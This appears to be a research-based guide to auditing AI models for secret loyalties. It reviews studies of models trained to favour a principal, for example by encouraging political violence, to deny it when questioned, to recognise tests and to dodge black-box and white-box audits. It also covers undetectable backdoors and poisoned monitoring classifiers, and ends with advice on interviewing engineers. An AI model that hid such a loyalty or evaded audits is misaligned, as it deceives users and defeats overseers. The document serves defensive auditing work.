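The most relevant experiment is in Lamerton and Roger's *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, which used three models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model encouraged acts such as political violence in about 70 per cent of test conversations where the user seemed extreme and the act would help one particular politician. When the user was not extreme or favoured another politician, the rate was at most 2.5 per cent.

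Lamerton and Roger then audited the models, giving the auditor one of five levels of prior knowledge. At level 1, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2, the auditor also knew about secret loyalties in general. At level 3, the auditor also knew the activation condition, at level 4 the principal instead, and at level 5 both.

At each level, the auditors tried five techniques with prompts written in advance. The simplest was to ask the model whom it served, when and how. Another was prefilling, in which the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the model continues. A model that has learned to deny a loyalty when asked may still complete a sentence that admits it. The other three were to put those opening words in what looks like the model's private notes, to remove the conversation format so that the model just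 continues a text, and to let the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

| Technique | Verified detections at levels 1–3 | At level 4 (principal known) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 0 of 270 | 11 of 90 |
| Prefilled answer | 0 of 270 | 0 of 90 |
| Prefilled private notes | 0 of 270 | 0 of 90 |
| Continuing a text | 0 of 270 | 5 of 90 |
| Model writes both sides | 0 of 270 | 5 of 90 |

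The table combines results from the three models. Even when it knew the principal's name, the auditor succeeded in only 21 of 450 attempts, or just under 5 per cent. Knowing the activation condition but not the principal did not help.

These rates may be a little pessimistic, because an answer that admitted to a loyalty counted only if it gave the politician, the activation condition and the resulting behaviour. In a real investigation, an answer that named only the politician would be a useful lead. But models also invent secret objectives when asked leading questions. Across all these tests, an automated judge flagged 106 answers as detections, and Lamerton and Roger read them and rejected 35. An auditor should therefore treat a model's confession as a reason to investigate further, and ask the same questions of a model that nobody suspects.

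### Automated conversations

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic researchers released in 2025, uses a language model as the auditor. The auditor model reads a brief, invents a situation and plays the user over several turns. It adapts its approach to the tested model's answers, which a fixed set of questions cannot do. Another model then grades the transcript.

Lamerton and Roger ran Petri 20 times for each model at each level of knowledge. At levels 1 to 4, the loyal models' grades were largely indistinguishable from those of ordinary models. At level 5, with both the principal and the activation condition in the brief, people reading the transcripts saw the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of runs. But they also saw similar behaviour in 70 per cent of runs with the smallest model before its loyalty training, so an auditor without that comparison could have wrongly concluded that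 an ordinary model had a secret loyalty.

Petri did even worse on three further models, which Lamerton and Roger had trained on a mixture of loyal and ordinary conversations. It triggered the loyalty in only 3 of 60 runs at level 5, although these models acted on it in 55 to 65 per cent of suitable test conversations. The loyalty seems to have depended on details of wording and pace that Petri did not reproduce. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make a loyalty work in more situations. That would make it more useful to the principal, but an auditor would also be more likely to trigger it by chance.

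### Comparing how the model treats different people

In a matched comparison, the auditor gives the model the same situation several times and changes only the name of the person or company that stands to benefit. Lamerton and Roger did this with the real principal, the politician to whom the model was secretly loyal, and four other politicians. With level 5 knowledge and fixed prompts, they detected loyalty to the real principal in 18 per cent of 50 attempts, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for the others. Petri's grades for the real principal also stood out on three of its four measures. At level 4, when the auditor did not know the activation condition, Petri's grades showed no meaningful difference.

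Comparing how a model treats different names suits an investigation of executives because the auditor already knows whose names to test. For example, the auditor could ask the model which of two suppliers a hospital should choose, giving both the same prices and service records, when one belongs to the chief executive and the other to a rival. The auditor should vary the order of the names in case it affects the answer, and repeat the test on a reference model, because a preference for one company may have an innocent cause.

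Suppose the suspect model recommends the chief executive's company 62 per cent of the time and a comparable rival 48 per cent of the time when each competes against the same third firm. A checkpoint from before the suspected change recommends them 55 and 50 per cent of the time. The excess favouritism is

(62 − 48) − (55 − 50) = 9 percentage points.

A model from another developer makes a useful second reference, since the same executive is unlikely to control both companies.

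Small biases take many trials to detect. If an unbiased model would recommend each company about half the time, the auditor needs roughly 1,600 answers per company for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point gap at the usual level of statistical significance. With 20 answers per company, the auditor could reliably detect only gaps of about 44 points or more. Twenty runs may be enough to catch a model that encourages violence on a politician's behalf, but not one that slightly favours companies in which the chief executive has invested.

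### How many tests would a search need?

An auditor who doesn't know the principal or the activation condition can list the possibilities for each and test every combination. Lamerton and Roger suggest this approach but warn that it quickly becomes impractical. The table uses assumed values of 40 possible conditions and 20 audits per combination.

| Possible principals | Calculation | Audits |
|---|---|---|
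| 25 people | 25 × 40 × 20 | 20,000 |
| 2,000 people | 2,000 × 40 × 20 | 1,600,000 |
| One named executive | 1 × 40 × 20 | 800 |
| One named executive and four people for comparison | 5 × 40 × 20 | 4,000 |

If each automated audit cost $2, the search would cost $40,000 for 25 people and $3.2 million for 2,000. Testing one executive against four comparison names would cost $8,000.

Banerjee argues that such a search is practical because the list of principals is short. He counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials in a few governments and the leaders of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if he includes every insider with access to training. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes a similar argument but adds that checking each principal takes a lot of testing. An auditor can test a suspected password by typing it in once, but loyalty to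 a person may appear only as a pattern across many kinds of conversation.

The argument is right about people but less convincing about interests, because the auditor also has to cover each person's companies, relatives and favourite causes, as in a search of the training data. If each of the 25 people had nine such interests, the list would grow to 250 principals and the search to 200,000 audits. The list of conditions is an even bigger problem, because 40 is an arbitrary number and nobody can list every possible password.

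A wider search also produces more false alarms. With 25 principals and 40 conditions, a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 of the 1,000 combinations. With 2,000 principals and the same 40 conditions, it would wrongly flag about 4,000 of 80,000. The auditor would then have to repeat the test on every flagged combination.

Specific suspicions help shorten both lists. Testing for loyalty to one named executive with nine related interests would require 8,000 audits. The company's records may also shorten the list of conditions. For example, if an unexplained batch of training examples concerns accounting software, the auditor can start with questions about accounting.

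The auditor can also search in two stages, first running each of the 1,000 combinations four times and then running the 100 most suspicious ones another 20 times. This takes 6,000 audits instead of 20,000. If the right combination activates the loyalty 40 per cent of the time, four runs have an 87 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. But the first stage is likely to miss a loyalty that seldom activates. If the right combination activates it only 5 per cent of the time, the chance is 19 per cent with four runs and 64 per cent with 20.

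### A blind auditing game

The experiments above used only black-box methods. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, compared investigators with different kinds of access. Their model had a hidden objective, though not a loyalty to a person. It did whatever it believed reward models would score highly. (A reward model is a program that imitates human ratings during reinforcement learning.)

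The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggested that it had learned a general objective of exploiting such errors, rather than only learning to exploit those 47. They also trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

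Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model. Three teams had the model's weights and a representative sample of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it.

This is encouraging evidence for deep access, but the game did not show how much access to the weights helped, as opposed to access to the data. The successful teams all found the few training documents that described the supposed errors. Some used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into concept-like features, and looked for text that strongly activated suspicious features. Others got the model to reveal secret information through aggressive questioning, which requires no access to weights. Marks and colleagues later found that the fastest team could have used a simpler search of the training data,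 which matched passages by meaning, instead of the autoencoder.

The result might also reflect who was on each team, since there were only four teams and they differed in size and background. An executive's engineers would be very unlikely to leave documents in the training data explaining the loyalty. If they trained the model on thousands of ordinary-looking answers instead, a team with the same access would find the loyalty much harder to detect.

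### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested investigators on many more models. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and what they called a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. These combinations produced 56 models.

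The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most tests, use one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated every investigation 16 times.

| What the investigator had | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and varied texts for the model to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
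| Chat and varied prompts for the model to write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Chat and varied prefilled answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's audits | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a helper model wrote many different prompts and the investigator saw all the answers. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. Steering models towards honesty, by adding a chosen pattern to their internal activity, often made them claim faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

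White-box tools helped with some models. When a model had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation, chat alone revealed this opposition in 1 of 16 investigations. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised the figure to 8, and an activation oracle, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's internal activity, raised it to 14. But black-box prefilling reached 15 on the same model. Across the models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. For models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it.

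AuditBench does not show that access to weights is unnecessary. The investigator was a small model that often failed to use good evidence. In one case the autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, which pointed directly to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A human expert, or one of the stronger models of late 2026, might have done better with the same information. The investigator also had no training data to examine, unlike the successful teams in the auditing game.

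The best black-box tools also require more access than an ordinary customer account provides. A public chat service normally puts every message into a conversation format, so customers usually can't have the model continue raw text or write the user's side of the conversation. An auditor would need the company's permission to do either, even without seeing the weights.

The average of 58 per cent also combines very different results for different models. Having the model continue texts worked in more than 80 per cent of investigations of models that had learned from documents, probably because the task resembled their training. For models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. An executive's engineers would probably use example conversations and take care to prevent confessions,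 so the results for these models are the better guide to a real case. Sheshadri and colleagues also used some of the secret loyalty models while developing their tools, which could make the tools perform better on secret loyalty than they would on a new behaviour.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found that the best method depended on the model and the secret. An auditor should therefore use several methods, and ask for both access to the weights and unrestricted prompting.

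### Examining internal activity

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These sometimes contain information that does not appear in the model's output. With white-box tools, auditors try to read the activations or measure how easily the model's behaviour changes.

The only published white-box detector built specifically for secret loyalties appears to be *LoyalLens*, a small project from a 2026 research sprint by a developer who goes by 2vane. It uses a probe, a simple formula trained to tell a loyal model's activations from a clean model's. The probe did this perfectly, even for prompts that never mentioned the principal. But the clean model's training differed only in about 120 tokens in the answers, and a real auditor would not have such a close match. A probe trained on one principal also did not work for another.

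Probes may also rely on clues that an auditor could find by reading the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* describes tests of probes meant to detect bias, flattery and deliberate underperformance. When the researchers removed text that gave the behaviour away, the probes' scores fell by 8 to 38 points on a standard accuracy measure where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance.

An auditor who has no theory about the principal could try the method that Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) present in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They take a clean reference model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learns to match the suspect's normal processing, but those prompts are unlikely to activate a rare hidden behaviour, so it doesn't learn that. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and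 calculates

score(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(suspect, x) − hₗ(reference, x)‖,

where hₗ is the list of activations at layer l for prompt x. A high score means that the suspect is processing the prompt in a way the reference has not learned.

One of their test models favoured economic redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. This is close to a narrow secret loyalty. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by score and measured how near the top the relevant groups came. The method scored about 0.63, compared with 0.31 for a random order and 1 for a perfect ranking. Related prompts also tended to score highly, so an auditor could get close to the activation condition without guessing it exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues had deliberately included a few such prompts because they thought any large collection would contain them. The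 method also needs a reference model that the auditor can trust, which might be a checkpoint from before the suspected change or a model from another developer.

Auditors can also test how readily the model learns the suspected behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but allow only a small fraction of its adjustable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour in a hidden form should need fewer changes to show it openly. They divide the strength of the behaviour after this restricted training by its strength after training in which all the adjustable weights could change.

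One experiment used five models that had been made to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from clean ones, but restricted training could. Another test used an ordinary Qwen model that was known to sometimes claim falsely that it had run code. With 5 per cent of the adjustable weights free to change, the ratio was 0.64 for false claims about code and 0.00 for two behaviours the model was not known to have.

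To test for loyalty to an executive this way, an auditor could write several hundred answers that openly favour the suspect, write matching sets that favour other business leaders, and train the model on each set. If the model learns to favour the suspect much faster than the others, and an earlier checkpoint does not, that would be evidence of a hidden bias. Kane and colleagues did not test loyalty to a person, and they caution that they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. One practical advantage is that a company could let an auditor retrain a model through a controlled service without handing over the weights.

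Researchers are also trying to get models to describe what they have learned. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a small add-on that makes such models report those behaviours. On AuditBench, an investigator using the add-on succeeded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier white-box tool. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues put the best black-box tool at 53 per cent, but Sheshadri and colleagues now report 58 per cent, so the add-on's lead over black-box methods is small.

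The add-on revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours in a copy of the auditing game's model, but never the objective that explained them. It was also less effective when researchers trained it on a model that already had the behaviour. The rate of correct reports fell from 22 to 8 per cent in one such case and from 26 to 10 per cent in another. An auditor should therefore train such a tool on a checkpoint from before the suspected change, if one exists.

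In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) found that introspection adapters missed some behaviours entirely and consistently reported wrong ones instead. Their add-on, which also uses the model's training data, detected all seven behaviours they tested and made false reports about half as often.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a retrained version and used another model to describe the difference in words. For most of the models they tested, the description included a word that the model had learned to conceal. The most useful activations came from before the user's message, so an auditor would not have to guess which question would reveal the secret. The method did worse than the best existing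 ones at detecting models that had become broadly harmful.

These results may overstate how well the tools would work in a real case. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk was about equally strong whatever the method. White-box tools often worked less well when the researchers had mixed the quirk into normal post-training than when they had added it afterwards, and generally worked much less well when a model had learned the quirk by copying another model's answers. Most test models get their hidden behaviour in a separate final step, whereas an executive's engineers could easily use either of the methods that made the tools less effective.

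### Backdoors that tests cannot find

Testing for backdoors, which are responses that an attacker can trigger with a particular kind of input, also has a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed that someone who trains a model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find. They proved this separately for auditors with black-box and white-box access, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains.

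The black-box version uses digital signatures, like those on provenance records. The attacker keeps a secret key and adds a check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it behaves normally. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which is practically impossible if the signature scheme is secure. The construction works for any kind of model, so black-box testing alone can't rule out a backdoor. But an auditor with white-box access might notice the added check.

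In the white-box version, an auditor who sees every weight and all the training data still cannot tell whether an attacker has tampered with the model. The proof covers models that use random Fourier features, which are much simpler than language models. Such a model converts each input into a set of randomly chosen waves and learns how much weight to give each. The attacker draws the waves from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Distinguishing them from truly random ones would require solving continuous learning with errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer.

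In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the result to larger neural networks and language models. Their proof assumes that the developer scrambles the finished program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Companies don't normally scramble their models, and an auditor could reasonably demand an unscrambled version.

The same year, Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two other colleagues proposed a defence that removes some backdoors without detecting them. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of the input x. A user can choose a random r, ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtract the second answer from the first to get f(x). The model never receives x, so a signature hidden in x has no effect. This works only for problems with the right mathematical structure, which questions to a chatbot lack.

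The limit matters most if an executive wants a model that obeys a secret password. A loyalty meant to influence ordinary customers has to activate in ordinary conversations, so an auditor can in principle encounter it. The proofs also cover only what an auditor can learn from the model and its training data. An auditor could still learn about the password from an engineer, or use a change log to find out who added the check.

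### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave well because it can tell it is being tested. Lamerton and Roger's instructions to Petri listed evidence that "the scenario is real" among the conditions that activate their models' loyalty. An obvious test would not meet that condition. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* predicts that a more capable loyal model will weigh the chance of detection each time and wait if a situation looks risky.

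A model doesn't need sophisticated reasoning to hide a secret loyalty from auditors. One of AuditBench's hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. An executive could similarly have a model behave impartially with anyone who mentions an audit or asks about hidden loyalties.

The auditor can make tests harder to recognise by taking real customer requests, removing personal details, and changing only the names. The auditor should send the requests through ordinary accounts at a normal rate, with the same system prompt and tools that customers get. This method suits matched comparisons because each request can be a routine question about suppliers or the news. The model's written reasoning may show that it has recognised a test, but if the reasoning doesn't mention one, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed.

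In 2025 Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it detected an evaluation, then steered its activations so that it behaved as if it were in normal use. An auditor with white-box access could run the same matched comparison with and without this kind of steering. If the model favoured the chief executive only when steered, that would deserve investigation, although steering can also produce behaviour that the model would never show otherwise.

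### Tools the company did not supply

Many of these tests depend on a language model to write prompts, conduct conversations or grade answers. Lamerton and Roger used Claude models for grading, AuditBench's investigator was a Claude model, and Anthropic researchers developed Petri. There is no sign that any of these tools is compromised. But an auditor who used Claude to investigate Anthropic's leaders would be relying on one of the company's models to test another. If the loyalty had spread between them, the model doing the testing might miss it.

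An attacker could also tamper with a monitoring model directly. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a classifier that screens a model's inputs and outputs. The classifier otherwise worked almost as well as before, so ordinary testing might not have revealed the change.

White-box tools can fail even when nobody has tampered with them. Activation oracles, for example, sometimes receive extra training on the model they are meant to examine. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles with this training became worse at reporting the concept that the model had learned to hide. A company could in good faith give the auditor an oracle adapted to its model, and the oracle could fail to report a secret loyalty.

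The auditor should therefore choose the tools, run them on machines the company doesn't control, and use judge models from at least two other developers. People should read all the important positive results and a random sample of the negative ones. Test scenarios should stay private, because engineers can train a model to behave well on published ones. Petri's default instructions are public, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that they also cover a fairly narrow range of situations.

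The auditor also needs to know how often the tools miss a loyalty in this model. To find out, the auditor can take an early checkpoint, train ten copies to be loyal to the suspect in different ways, and mix them with ten copies given similar but neutral training. Colleagues who don't know which copies are which then run the full set of tests. The copies should stay in a secure facility, and at least some should acquire the loyalty through normal post-training or from another model's answers, because loyalties acquired in these ways are harder to detect.

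If the tests find only three of the ten loyal copies, a clean result on the deployed model is only weak evidence that the model has no secret loyalty. Suppose the auditor initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the deployed model was loyal, and the tests never flag a neutral model. A clean result lowers that chance only to about 15 per cent. If the tests find nine of the ten, a clean result lowers it to about 2 per cent, provided that any real loyalty is no better hidden than the ones the auditor planted.

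## Interviewing engineers in confidence

Tests can show that a model favours the chief executive, and records can show which account uploaded the data that caused this. To find out why the data was uploaded, the auditor will usually have to ask someone. An engineer may remember a request made in a corridor, a colleague who refused to do the work, or a training run that nobody logged.

### How frauds come to light

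The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about people who defraud their own employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43 per cent of them, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit exposed 15 per cent and external audit only 2 per cent, although 83 per cent of the organisations had outside auditors checking their accounts. Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months before detection, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees.

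The 2 per cent figure is a poor guide to what an auditor could find in a targeted investigation, because most external auditors check whether the accounts are broadly right rather than pursue a particular suspect. The survey may also have missed some successes by external auditors, because they made up only 2 per cent of respondents and each respondent described only the largest case they had recently investigated. ACFE also counted only completed investigations with an identified culprit.

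*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Someone other than the company's management or board exposed 152 of them. Employees did so in 17 per cent of those 152 cases, the media and industry regulators in 13 per cent each, auditors in about 10 per cent and the SEC in 7 per cent. Employees' share is smaller than in the ACFE survey partly because the researchers credited whoever started the chain of events that led to exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not the accountant Sherron Watkins.

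The share of frauds revealed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 per cent after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the new legal protection for employees had a similar effect. Financial rewards did seem to matter. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

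All these percentages describe frauds that somebody caught. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected, with a plausible range of 24 to 45 per cent. They compared how often frauds surfaced at Arthur Andersen's former clients, which came under intense scrutiny after Enron collapsed, with how often they surfaced at other companies. Employees may be much less important in the undetected cases, since a fraud that no employee notices or reports is more likely to stay hidden. There are no comparable figures for secret loyalties. Engineers are worth interviewing because they have the relevant knowledge, and the fraud statistics make it plausible that some of them will share it.

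### Choosing whom to meet, and where

The auditor should copy the logs and messages before inviting anyone to an interview, because the invitations will alert the suspects. The auditor can then find most of the interviewees by using the access logs to list everyone who touched the suspicious data, checkpoint or routing rule in the relevant weeks. The auditor can add people whom the logs might miss, such as contractors, executive assistants and engineers who have left. The list should also include a few people with no connection to the suspicious work, so that it reveals less about what the auditor suspects.

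The auditor should interview junior staff first. They often did the work themselves, and the auditor can compare their accounts with what their managers say later. Junior staff will also tell colleagues about the interviews, so the auditor should finish the first round within a day or two and interview the managers soon afterwards.

No company lawyer or manager should attend the interviews. UN inspectors in Iraq had trouble getting candid answers from scientists when government officials sat in. A witness who wants a lawyer should have one, paid for from the audit's budget. Companies often pay for employees' lawyers in investigations, and a lawyer who hopes for more of that work has some reason to keep the company happy.

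The auditor should hold interviews away from the office and its badge readers, and arrange them without using company calendars, laptops or phones. Everyone should get an appointment of the same length, because colleagues will draw conclusions if most interviews last 40 minutes and one lasts three hours. If an engineer needs more time, the auditor should arrange a separate conversation.

Two auditors should attend, one to ask questions and one to take notes. An audio recording would be more accurate, but a voice is easy to recognise, and California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. The witness should be able to read and correct the notes without taking a copy back to work.

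### What to ask

Much of the research on interviewing comes from police work. *A critical analysis of gender-based violence reporting and evidence building applications (GBVxTech)* summarises evidence that open questions produce more detailed and accurate answers than yes/no questions or a choice of set answers. They are also less likely to suggest the answer. But interviewers tend to ask specific questions. In the British PEACE model, which *The Segmented Interview* describes as the most thoroughly tested, interviewers start by asking for a full account and don't interrupt it. Follow-up questions are still necessary, because truthful people leave out details they have forgotten or think unimportant.

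The table applies this to an engineer whose account uploaded 12,000 answers about accounting software shortly before the final training run.

| Stage | What the auditor might ask | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | "Tell me about your work in the two weeks before the final run." | To hear what the engineer remembers and considers important |
| Details | "How did the finance examples get into the dataset? Who asked for them, and in what words?" | To trace the request to a person |
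| Doubts | "What did people disagree about at the time?" | To learn of objections without suggesting that anyone did wrong |
| Documents | "This log shows an upload from your account at 11.40 p.m. What was happening?" | To test the account and prompt further memories |
| Gaps | "Who else would know about this? What should I have asked?" | To find witnesses and records that the logs missed |

The auditor holds back the upload log until the fourth stage so that nobody can tailor their account to it. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2020) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and did so more often when interviewers revealed it late or gradually than at the start. Small studies may have exaggerated some of these effects, according to the review. Holding documents back may do little harm, since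 *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (2024) found that the timing did not affect rapport or how much new information people gave.

In a 2006 Swedish experiment, Maria Hartwig and colleagues had police trainees question mock suspects about a simple event. Trainees who had learned to use evidence strategically were right 85 per cent of the time about whether a suspect was lying, compared with 56 per cent for the others. An auditor should not expect such accuracy with engineers. Someone who uploads data every day may have forgotten one upload six months ago, so a mismatch between their account and the log is a reason to ask more questions. The notes should separate what the engineer said before seeing the log from what they said afterwards.

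The auditor should stay neutral even when an answer seems false. *Police–suspect interactions and confession rates are affected by suspects’ alcohol and drug use status in low-stakes crime interrogations* cites a meta-analysis in which information-gathering interviews produced fewer false confessions than accusatory ones, without a large drop in true confessions. If accused, a frightened junior engineer might accept blame for something a manager did.

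Witnesses will disagree, and the notes should preserve their disagreements. If one engineer remembers the chief executive asking for the examples and another remembers the head of product asking, the auditor should record both accounts and what each engineer could have heard. Writing early on that "leadership" requested the work would hide which leader asked, which the auditor has to determine. The two interviewers should also record separately any disagreement between them about what a witness meant.

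### Whom the company's lawyer represents

An engineer may have talked to the company's lawyers before the auditor arrives. In a friendly conversation about their own work, engineers can easily forget that these lawyers represent the company, so American lawyers begin such interviews with an Upjohn warning, named after a 1981 Supreme Court case. They tell the employee that they represent only the company, that the conversation is privileged, and that the privilege belongs to the company. The company can therefore give the employee's answers to prosecutors or anyone else later without asking the employee.

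Privilege is a right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of legal proceedings. In the Upjohn case, a drug company had questioned its managers about payments to foreign officials, and the tax authorities wanted the answers. The Supreme Court held that the privilege covered what employees told the company's lawyers to help the company get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who has told a company lawyer about a strange training run can still tell the auditor about it, although the company may object to questions about what the engineer and the lawyer said to each other.

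Legal privilege becomes a problem when executives are the suspects, because a company's officers and directors normally decide whether to waive it. A chief executive might help decide whether a regulator sees interview notes that incriminate them. American courts do not protect communications meant to further a crime or fraud, but someone has to persuade a judge that this exception applies. It is safer for independent directors to hire their own law firm and for the board to give them sole control of the privilege over the firm's work.

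A case at the chipmaker Broadcom shows how badly witnesses can misunderstand their position. In 2006 its finance chief, William Ruehle, talked to the company's lawyers about how it had dated its stock options. The same firm was also representing him in related lawsuits, and he later said he did not remember a warning. Broadcom allowed the lawyers to pass his statements to prosecutors. In 2009 an appeals court ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect the statements, because he knew when he made them that the lawyers would share them with Broadcom's outside auditors.

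An AI auditor could ask to be hired through a law firm, which might make the interview notes privileged. But if the law firm's client is the company, the company might control the notes. If the auditor instead works separately, a court can order the auditor to hand over the notes. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to create a special privilege for accountants' working papers, partly because an independent auditor has duties to the public.

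### What the auditor can truthfully promise

A promise of complete confidentiality would be false. The auditor could say something like this at the start of each interview:

> I work for the body that ordered this audit. I am not your lawyer or the company's. I will not give the company your name unless the law requires me to, and in that case I will try to warn you first. Somebody may still guess that you told me something. I cannot guarantee that nobody will retaliate against you or that you are not in legal trouble yourself. You can talk to your own lawyer before you answer.

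Warning witnesses about the risks of talking will make some of them say less, but they deserve to know those risks before they take them. The auditor can also limit the damage from a leak by using codes instead of names in the interview notes and letting only two people see the list that matches codes to names. The auditor's own organisation needs to follow the same rules, because someone at Arthur Andersen evidently told Enron who had been questioning its accounts.

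### Forty interviews, four possible sources

Suppose an auditor interviews 40 employees and reports, without naming anyone, that one of them said the chief executive asked for the accounting examples at a meeting on 3 March. Only four of the 40 attended that meeting, which raises the chance of guessing the source at random from 2.5 to 25 per cent. If the chief executive trusts one of the four completely and knows that another arrived late and missed the request, two people are left, and the chief executive can punish both. Interviewing 400 employees instead of 40 would not have protected the source better, because the chief executive need only consider those who could have known about the request.

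The auditor can often protect the source by finding the same fact elsewhere. If 60 employees could open the calendar invitation for the meeting, and its description mentions the accounting examples, the report can cite the invitation instead. But requesting that one invitation the morning after an interview would identify the witness almost as clearly as naming them. The auditor can avoid this by copying the calendars before the interviews begin.

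Exact quotations can also reveal who the source is. The four people at the meeting may remember the request in different words, and an executive who suspects a leak can give each person a slightly different version of a story and see which one appears. The auditor should paraphrase, leave out unnecessary dates, and ask every later witness the same questions, whether or not they attended the meeting.

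If a fact has no second source, the witness should decide how the auditor uses it. The auditor can explain, for example, that only four people could have supplied the fact, and ask whether to publish it, use it only as a lead or leave it out. Some witnesses may prefer to be identified, because an employee claiming retaliation usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who had spoken, which is harder for someone who has tried to remain anonymous.

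### Coached answers

A company can legitimately prepare employees for interviews by explaining the process and reminding them to tell the truth, but it might also use the preparation to suggest answers. If six engineers all call the accounting batch "a routine quality improvement", the auditor should ask where the phrase came from. It might have come from a lawyer's briefing, or from the title of a task that all six worked on.

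Auditors can most easily test for coaching by asking about details that nobody expected to matter. They can ask each engineer to sketch how data moved from the generating model to the training run, and to mark who could have stopped it. Honest sketches will differ in places because people saw different parts of the work. Auditors should also ask each engineer whether anyone discussed the interview with them beforehand, and check the answers against the records. A rehearsed answer can still be true, so an auditor who sees signs of coaching should look for other evidence.

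### Retaliation

Employees have good reason to worry about retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found that in 45 per cent of the cases exposed by employees, the employee did not identify themselves publicly. Of the named employees, 82 per cent alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. This figure does not measure the risk to a typical witness, because it relies on allegations and people who expected worse treatment may never have spoken up.

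An AI company can punish an engineer in ways that leave little trace, such as giving the engineer's project less computing power, withholding new shares or delaying a promotion. An engineer on a work visa who loses the job may also have to leave the country.

California's SB 53 protects only some witnesses. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report certain dangers or violations to the authorities or to suitable people inside the company. An engineer who wrote training examples that flatter the chief executive may not have such a job, and a model that recommends the chief executive's companies may not pose a catastrophic risk. The law also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and to send quarterly reports to their officers and directors, though they need not send them to any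 officer or director whom the employee has accused.

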